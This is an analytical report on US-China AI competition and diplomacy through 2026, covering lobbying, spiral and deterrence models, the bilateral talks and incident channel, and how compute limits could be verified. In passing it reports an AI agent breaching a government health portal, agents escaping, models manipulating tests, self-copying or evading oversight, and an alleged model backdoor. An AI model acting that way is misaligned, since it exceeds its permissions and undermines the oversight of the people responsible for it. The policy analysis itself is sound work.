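Some critics argue that American companies are mainly racing each other. The most prominent, Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls the story of a race between the United States and China for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a similar argument that the real race to AGI is between companies mostly based in the United States.

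An article in Transformer, which draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, points out that China's main national plan for AI is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Chinese government has also not brought the country's compute under central control, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, but they have far less money for it than their American competitors.

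The critics' best evidence is how companies use China in their lobbying. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every policy the company proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. Kevin O'Leary, an investor who faces local opposition to a huge data centre in Utah, told CNN viewers to stop building data centres if they wanted China to take over, according to Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*. The technology chief of Palantir, a defence contractor, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China", as reported in Povolny (2025), *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*.

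Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same threat. Anthropic says the United States must restrict chip exports to stay ahead of China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology. Each company's advice closely matches its own interests, which would be surprising if fear of China were guiding that advice. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the idea of an arms race helps make the largest companies seem too strategically important to fail.

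Lobbying shows how companies use the fear of China, but not why they hurry. Better evidence that they hurry for commercial reasons comes from early 2023, when the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in releasing AI. Google was reacting to ChatGPT, an American product, and no Chinese company was close to matching it. A Chinese company, DeepSeek, had a similar effect two years later. After it released R1, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The pressure was commercial even though the rival was foreign, and DeepSeek might have had the same effect if it had been based in Canada.

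Common Dreams goes too far in calling the threat from China "nothing more than a performative manipulation", because officials can act on a fear whether or not companies exploit it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the academic and policy literature and finds that the idea of an AI cold war comes largely from governments and policy experts who treat AI as a matter of national security. Biden's officials kept China at the centre of their AI policy in private as well as in public. They also limited chip exports, which cost American chipmakers sales, so they were not simply doing what the industry wanted.

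Companies may nevertheless have helped to create the fear. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the national commission that warned in 2021 that China's progress in AI "should concern all Americans". Many of the commission's other members also came from the industry. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a vast project to build AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Others may have believed similar warnings, which can then affect policy even if they began as sales pitches.

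Companies hurry mainly to beat each other. Governments could restrain them all at once with rules that apply to every developer, but fear of China makes such rules harder to pass. Lawfare quotes Vice-President JD Vance's concern that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators of both parties who want to beat China, and Altman's request for regulation "that does not slow us down". The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, calls the fear of losing ground to China the companies' principal argument against regulation.

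That argument does not always succeed. California's governor vetoed the safety-testing bill in 2024 mainly because it covered only the largest models, and a year later he signed a law requiring frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York has passed a similar law. Trump's December 2025 order lets the federal government challenge such state laws in court before Congress has passed a replacement.

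## Do the United States and China misread each other, or do their interests conflict?

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis described two models of how states come into conflict. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility. Leaders assume that others can see their motives, so when a rival objects to their precautions, they suspect it of planning aggression. Because these fears are mistaken, reassurance can reduce them. In the deterrence model, one state wants something at the other's expense and will take it if the other looks weak. Reassurance then invites exploitation, and firmness works better. Europe before 1914 is the usual example of a spiral, while Britain's concessions to Hitler show what can happen when a state tries to reassure an aggressor.

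Each model's remedy does harm if the other model is correct, because threats frighten a state that only wants security and concessions encourage one that wants more. Jervis thought that supporters of the two models mostly disagreed about the intentions of a particular adversary, which in his day was the Soviet Union. In game theory terms, both states in the spiral model have stag hunt preferences but neither realises that the other does, while in the deterrence model at least one state has prisoner's dilemma preferences.

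The models lead to different expectations about talks on AI:

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| What each side wants from talks | To explain itself and learn what the other fears | For at least one side, concessions that improve its position |
| What they can agree on | More over time, as confidence grows | Only what costs neither side an advantage |
| If one side relaxes a restriction | The other relaxes one too | The other takes the benefit and carries on |
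| If one side adds a restriction | The other retaliates | The other becomes more cautious |

Two states' interests can conflict even if neither is an aggressor. Only one country can lead in AI, so two governments that both want the lead may understand each other perfectly and still be opposed. Their willingness to talk is also poor evidence for either model, since honest and exploitative states would both attend talks. The issues they raise, the agreements they sign and their actions between meetings are more informative.

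### The first talks, 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI, and that the two sides authorised further talks. Fudan University in Shanghai also traces the official dialogue to this meeting.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, said that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The only participant the newspaper names is Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department,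 so this account may mainly reflect the American side's disappointment.

If China used a safety meeting to bargain for chips, its behaviour fits the deterrence model. But a government that feared containment would also want to discuss export controls first, because they were its best evidence of American intentions. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, describes a difference in approach that could also explain this behaviour. Western governments tend to think that rules and transparency gradually build trust, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. If she is right, the Chinese wanted some trust in place before they would use the method the Americans offered for building it.

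The two delegations also differed in expertise and aims. Technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch between technical experts and political officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted to manage specific risks. Because their aims differed, the delegations could disappoint each other even if both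 acted in good faith.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says that the agreement took more than a year to negotiate, and that China diverged from Russia by talking to Washington about AI and nuclear weapons.

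Neither side gave up much in the accord. A leader who let a machine decide on a nuclear launch would lose control of the weapons, so each government had reason to avoid this whatever the other did. The deterrence model predicts agreements of this kind. Still, the accord may have given each side a little more confidence that the other shared its view. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it does not clearly rule out AI in the systems that warn leaders of an attack, where an error could also start a war. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of these first talks as modest.

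Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem very interested. The Geneva channel ended with Biden's presidency.

### Why the talks resumed

The Trump administration changed its attitude in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at hacking. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the model in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said at the time that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental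 dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Neither government had given the other much new reason for trust. A sufficiently frightening technology can apparently get suspicious governments to talk, but these two may not have been frightened of the same thing. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories doubted they would ever catch up. A Chinese official could worry about Mythos because it was dangerous, and ask for safeguards, or because it was American, and ask for chips.

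The AI talks took months to arrange. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to agree on little more than basic terms at the first meeting, such as what counts as a frontier model. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York on 20 September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans used the talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

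Washington put the Treasury in charge, which placed AI safety in the same talks as tariffs. American participants had complained in Geneva that China mixed safety with trade, but Washington's choice made it easier to mix the two.

### What did the two governments agree in September?

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and afterwards each government published a list of results. Stan quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) describes the Chinese one.

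| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The texts differ mainly over the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's new term for AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The word matters little, but the episode shows that one side can announce an agreement the other has not quite made.

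The governments differ more over what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the dialogue an important pathway to AI that benefits everyone and said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. Both governments have said clearly what they want, and better communication would not resolve the conflict between their aims.

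The two governments agree about some dangers posed by others. Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Neither government gives the other an advantage by stopping terrorists, so both models allow for agreement here.

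### How would the incident channel work?

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Triolo told VOA, an American government-funded broadcaster, that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it, and technical staff would have to run the system.

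Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into computers in the other country without permission. This has already happened between friendly countries. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested a higher threshold, serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

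The channel addresses a clear case of the spiral model. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack and retaliate, especially if it had little time to investigate. A warning would help only if the other side believed it. Suppose a Chinese hospital's computers fail, and Beijing thinks an American AI system is equally likely to have caused the failure by accident or on purpose. If Washington would call it an accident in either case, Beijing learns nothing from the message. But if Washington would always report a real accident, and would claim an accident after only one in five deliberate attacks, Beijing should raise the probability of an accident from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%.

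The warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed the damage, because an attacker would usually want to keep the attack a surprise. The channel could therefore be useful even between governments that expect each other to lie when it benefits them. But early warnings reveal weaknesses. A company that reports how its agent escaped tells a rival something about what the agent can do, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

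Xinhua reports that, in a separate arrangement, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the summit's working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct line for serious incidents.

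It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Reports on the summit describe a meeting of the leaders but mention no separate session on AI, no definition of an incident and no working channel. The two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the round, or held a separate session without announcing it. Either way, there is no public result to check.

Accounts of what the leaders agreed about AI differ. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version is much weaker because it would let a drone choose its own targets once a person had launched the operation.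 VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI but did not say what they would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Xi called on both sides to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He was speaking of AI in general, and the article does not mention military decisions.

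Each government can learn little from such an understanding except that the other wants to appear restrained. Both armed forces have reasons to use AI for speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to decide and act faster than its adversaries, and the Pentagon set the same aim in its January memorandum. A commander who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds still counts as "involved". Liao supports the principle but says that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

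### How do the grievances look from the other capital?

Between meetings, each government has taken steps that the other regards as hostile. American limits on chip exports are the oldest and most important of these steps. On 16 November 2026, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened them again. The new rules cover advanced chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

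In Washington, the rules look like a way to close a loophole that lets Chinese laboratories use chips over the internet that they can't buy, including for work that helps the armed forces. Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. In Beijing, the same rules look like proof that the United States wants to stop China's development and is also using talk of safety to do so.

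Beijing is right that the immediate purpose of the controls is to slow China's progress in AI, and American officials say so. Chinese leaders could be mistaken about the further purpose. They see a plan to keep China poor and weak, while some American officials may want only to keep advanced AI away from China's military. But a sincere denial from an American official would not reassure Chinese leaders much, because the policy would still harm Chinese companies.

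China's response to the partial relaxation of American chip controls is also hard to classify. Trump's administration has allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second-tier AI chip, under licence. According to Bessent, China has ordered few of them because it is building its own chip industry. Under the spiral model, we would expect China to ease somewhat in return, and under the deterrence model, we would expect it to rush to buy. China may have held back because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. But it wanted to make more of its own chips long before the American controls of October 2022, so distrust cannot be the whole explanation. Trump described the dilemma in November, when he said that if America does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

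China can also put pressure on the United States. American industry needs gallium, germanium and antimony, and China has suspended its ban on exporting them to the United States only until late November 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules if the two sides could not resolve the dispute. Beijing sees its restrictions on these minerals as a response to American pressure, but they also give American manufacturers a reason to stop depending on China.

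The dispute over DeepSeek is a better example of a spiral. In mid-October, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the company's AI from their systems. An official worried about sensitive data would regard this as ordinary caution, since the order does not stop DeepSeek from selling to anyone else. But the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far, and the Fudan scholar in Global Times took the order as a sign that America considers China's progress a threat in itself.

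Chinese organisations take similar precautions. Xiao recounts that the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after China's national database of software flaws reported an alleged backdoor in the model. Each country is protecting its own computers, which threatens nobody, but each suspects the other of political motives.

The accusations of copying have grown more serious. In April 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American frontier models by distillation, and said that this strips away the original models' safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times, the memo did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice. But by September, the FBI and the National Security Agency were saying that Beijing probably knew of it.

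The release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, intensified the dispute over these two accusations. Xiao says it shocked Silicon Valley and led to more claims of copying. Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Many Americans suspect theft when a Chinese model nearly matches theirs, but a Chinese engineer who has worked with fewer chips hears that accusation as a refusal to believe that a Chinese company could have done it honestly.

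Investigators could settle some of this by establishing who copied what, but that would not decide whether distillation should be allowed. Distillation lets the follower catch up for less money, which hurts the leader, so the two sides would have opposite interests even if they agreed on every fact.

### How do analysts on each side explain the conflict?

Xiao's account comes closest to the spiral model. She describes how each side's restrictions could provoke more from the other and undermine the dialogue, and she finds contradictions in both governments' conduct. Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat. Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has not publicly said what it wants from them, which leaves the Americans to set much of the agenda.

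She proposes starting with three kinds of risk:

- **Misuse by criminals and terrorists**, where the governments could list critical infrastructure that deserves protection and kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack that both consider unacceptable.
- **Malfunctions of advanced systems**, where a technical group could compare methods of testing and reporting.
- **Wider social effects**, such as harm to children and lost jobs, which are less politically sensitive.

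She would also name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies before building a full crisis system, because much of the expertise is in companies and universities while the authority to act is in government. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China also argues for narrow cooperation, including talks on terminology and on how to classify risks. Common definitions would not remove a conflict of interests, but they could prevent a quarrel in which one side is talking about a hacking tool and the other about a machine that escapes control.

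Other Chinese scholars are closer to the deterrence model and see the United States as the state with hostile aims. The Fudan scholar in Global Times warns that America could use the language of arms control to lock in its advantage. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said after the Shenzhen summit that it would not change America's fundamental choice to compete with China, and that China should not have "excessive illusions". He also called the summit the friendliest of the year's three meetings, so he evidently thinks a friendly tone is compatible with a lasting conflict.

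American sceptics often say the same about China. Remler thinks China is behind in the race to AGI rather than deliberately staying out of it. The Los Angeles Times describes a wider American suspicion that Beijing emphasises how far behind it is to win concessions, as Washington believes it did when China joined the World Trade Organization. But China does have a shortage of compute, so it does not need to lie about being behind to ask for favourable terms.

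Some American suspicion of China's AI plans goes further than the evidence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, says that people in the American AI industry are so convinced of AGI's importance that they can't believe China is not focused on it too. Some wonder whether China's focus on practical applications hides an AGI programme "in the mountains somewhere", but most insiders think that Beijing's instructions to its companies reflect its true priorities. The suspicion is close to the error in the spiral model, because people who expect a rival to think as they do can take even the absence of a threat as a sign of concealment.

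Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, puts more weight on the balance of power. He told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. On this view, either government could refuse limits on AI without misunderstanding the other, because the United States wants to stay ahead and China hopes to overtake it. He thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. But he also said dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, a limited step that reduces misreading without restricting the technology.

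Supporters of talks ask for little more than that. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. He and McGuire disagree mainly about what such a conversation might lead to, and the talks so far have been too few and too modest to settle the question.

### Which model fits better?

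The spiral model fits the quarrels over DeepSeek and Claude, the suspicion of a hidden AGI programme, and the danger that an accident could be mistaken for an attack. In each case, accurate information would leave at least one side less afraid. The model may also explain part of what went wrong in Geneva, where the delegations had come for different purposes.

Chip controls and copying fit a real conflict of interests better, because each helps one country at the other's expense. The United States wants to keep its lead and China wants to end it. But their fears could be defensive, and neither country is necessarily an aggressor of the kind Jervis had in mind. China might want to catch up so that nobody can coerce it, and the United States might want to stay ahead for the same reason.

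The two governments' behaviour around the Shenzhen summit does not show whether they misread each other or their interests conflict. Xiao had advised against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and Washington announced new ones three days before the leaders met. China did not retaliate at once, and Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, so restrictions do not always lead straight to retaliation. This may show that firmness works, or Beijing may have been friendly to stop further controls, as the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggests. The threatened countermeasures might also come later.

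Neither government has yet taken the kind of step that would show whether they misread each other or their interests conflict. The Lima accord and the Shenzhen understanding require little beyond what both governments would want to do anyway, and a dialogue takes only officials' time. China could report a serious accident in one of its laboratories before anyone else discovered it. The United States could postpone a planned chip restriction and watch whether China offered something of similar value, such as allowing outside experts to test a frontier model. A single refusal would prove little, but repeated refusals would support the sceptics.

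The two countries' conflicting interests also make their misreadings harder to correct. Because Washington openly uses chip controls to slow China down, Chinese officials have good reason to check whether an American safety proposal has the same purpose. American officials suspect China's calls for restraint, even sincere ones, because China would benefit if American laboratories slowed down. Talks about accidents are the most likely to avoid this problem, since a warning about an escaped AI agent does not require either country to give up its competitive position.

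## Can states limit AI without trusting each other?

A government could lose far more by limiting AI development than by warning about an accident, because its rival might secretly carry on. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, still thinks such limits are possible. She argues that the United States and China do not need shared values, as long as they agree on what would be catastrophic for both. Her examples are AI systems that copy themselves on their own, speed up the development of their successors, evade oversight, or help someone cause mass harm with biological or cyber weapons.

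She would not negotiate a speed limit for AI. Instead, the two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps to slow or pause if the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. She suggests these signs:

- AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research on its own.
- Models make more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests.
- Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities.
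- A developer's use of compute grows unusually fast.
- Developers adopt methods that leave people less able to see what their systems are doing.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* similarly proposes much stricter testing for models that pass an early-warning threshold than for those below it.

Each government would still need to know that the other was slowing down. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that states are better off complying. Governments would then have to trust the method of checking rather than each other's intentions. But an outsider can estimate only one of her five signs, the growth in compute. Checking the other four requires access to a developer's models and records.

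### What could inspectors check?

Most proposals for verification focus on compute, because few companies can make the chips that frontier models require.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Secrets it reveals | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip sales and location | Who has how many chips, and roughly where | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and what any chip is doing | How much compute each owner has | Sales records and export licences do, but no shared register |
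| Watching power and heat | Large data centres, and whether they are running | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | The location and size of sites, including military ones | Yes, governments can do it with satellites |
| On-site inspection | The number, type and wiring of chips at a site | Sites that nobody has declared | Layout, security and possibly the models | For nuclear weapons, but not for AI |
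| Declared training runs | The size and purpose of a run | Runs that nobody declares | Methods, data and possibly the model | In part under national rules, but not between rivals |
| Chips with built-in reporting | Whether a chip has kept to an agreed rule | Chips without the device, or with a compromised one | Little if the design is sound, a lot if it has a backdoor | Only as a proposal |

A chip can help prove its location. A server in a known place sends it a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, provided nobody has copied the secret key that identifies it. Power and heat are harder to fake, since a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat that it must get rid of. But a data centre serving millions of customers looks much the same from above as one training a new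 model.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer would save copies of the model during training, and the inspectors would pick two successive copies, redo the training between them and check whether the result matched the later copy. This could catch a developer that lied about what its chips were doing, but the inspectors would need the model and the training data. A state would be unlikely to give a rival access to these unless the check took place in a sealed facility that neither side could secretly copy from.

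Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building much of this checking into the hardware. Each AI chip would have a second, smaller processor that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done, or stop it from breaking an agreed rule. A secure enclosure would disable the device if someone tampered with it. In principle, a government could confirm that no chip in a building had taken part in a forbidden training run without learning anything else about the work there.

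Governments would suspect each other of hiding a backdoor in the device's design, much as people have long suspected America's National Security Agency of weakening encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor. They would still need an enclosure that both trusted, or several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

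Representatives of each bloc would also watch the factories, and testers would take apart perhaps one device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 rigged devices into production, the testers would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of picking at least one. This is fairly good protection against a state that wants to rig enough chips to train a model, but almost none against one that wants to steal a finished model, since a single compromised device may be enough for that, as Aarne and Petrie note.

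Chips already in use lack the device, so states would have to register them and watch for secret stockpiles. Aarne and Petrie expect states to miss some unregistered compute but doubt it would be enough to matter for the most powerful models. Whether they are right depends on how much a cheating state could do with a small hidden site.

### How long could a hidden site stay hidden?

Suppose a frontier model takes one month to train at a full-size data centre that draws 1,000 megawatts. A state that has promised not to train the model does so anyway at a hidden site with 5% of that capacity, so training takes 20 months. The site draws 50 megawatts and could pass for a large factory. If the other side's satellites, inspectors and spies have a 10% chance of finding it each month, the chance that they miss it for all 20 months is 0.9^20, or about 12%. They therefore have an 88% chance of catching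 the violation before training ends.

Now suppose engineers learn to train the same model with a third of the compute. The run takes less than seven months, and the chance of detection falls to about 50%. To get back to 88%, the other side would have to raise its monthly chance of finding the site from 10% to 27%.

Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. If a response takes three months, a discovery in the last three months of the run comes too late. The chance of a timely discovery is then 83% for the 20-month run and 32% for the shorter one.

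These figures are illustrations, and the real monthly chance is unknown. They also assume that the chance of detection stays the same however long a site has escaped notice, but a site that has gone unnoticed for a year may be well hidden. If half of all hiding places carry a 20% monthly risk of detection and the other half carry none, the average risk at the start is still 10%, but the chance of catching a 20-month run drops from 88% to 49%.

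### Why would an agreement get harder to keep?

Checks that work at first may stop working because training becomes more efficient or because states keep accumulating chips during a pause. Gan analyses the second reason in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the main example, a leader and a follower agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months, while their safety research continues and their compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader has to discover the breach and respond within that time.

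Gan gives each state a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, 1 if both race and 0.6 if only the other cheats. Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. With monitoring, a state that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, and both end up with 1. If the chance of timely discovery is q, cheating is worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2.

This equals 2.5 when q is about 32%, so a fairly small chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and a rival government that thought its survival was at stake would probably want much better odds of catching it.

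The monitoring has to achieve that 32% within the response time, so a shorter response time requires more frequent discoveries. If w is the response time in months, the states need at least 0.383 / w discoveries per month on average. More monitoring also costs more. In Gan's example, each state gains 1.5 from the agreement and pays 27 times the monthly rate of discovery, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. Putting the two limits together, the agreement works only while

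w ≥ 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls to this level after 18.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth. Other assumptions move the date:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
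| The response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The states are equals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Shared standards of safety research make the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both states, so each has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay for more monitoring. Near-equal rivals find an agreement harder to keep because either could pull ahead quickly. Gan's results suggest that an agreement would be easier to keep while one country still has a clear lead, although that is when the leader is least likely to want one.

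The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a US-China pause from 2035 to 2040 in which inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Five years is much longer than any period in the table. Such a pause would need far cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or a limit on new chips, because growth in compute shortens the response time.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When he uses the much higher risks of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating rival overtake it than resume racing. Its threat to resume is not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly, so the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

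States in this model still need some trust in each other, even with monitoring. Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so both states may still race if they expect the worst of each other. With a discovery rate of 0.05 a month at the start of the pause, Gan's payoffs give a trust threshold of about 43%. Wagman is right that states could cooperate without believing in each other's goodwill, but each would have to think it reasonably likely that fear of discovery would restrain the other.

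Gan accounts for the resources that monitoring requires but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. He cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because a state that reveals enough to prove it is complying may expose itself to attack.

### Is AI more like nuclear or biological weapons?

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited this danger for nuclear missiles. New START, which took effect in February 2011, capped long-range nuclear weapons and let each country inspect the other's bases at short notice up to 18 times a year. It did not cover every weapon, but a speaker on a Lawfare podcast valued it as a restraint that each side could verify. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how to build one.

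New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, ending decades of limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, according to IGCC's *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?* (2026). Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal obstructed an extension. Kay Bailey Hutchison, a former American ambassador to NATO, told PBS that the treaty had never had enough verification. Her interviewer replied that without a treaty there would be no verification at all. Inspections helped two enemies comply with the treaty for years, but they could not make either side want to renew it.

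The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while a member, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president admitted it in 1992. Negotiators later drafted rules for inspections, but the United States rejected them in 2001, partly because it feared inspectors might learn its biotechnology companies' secrets and doubted that inspections would catch cheats.

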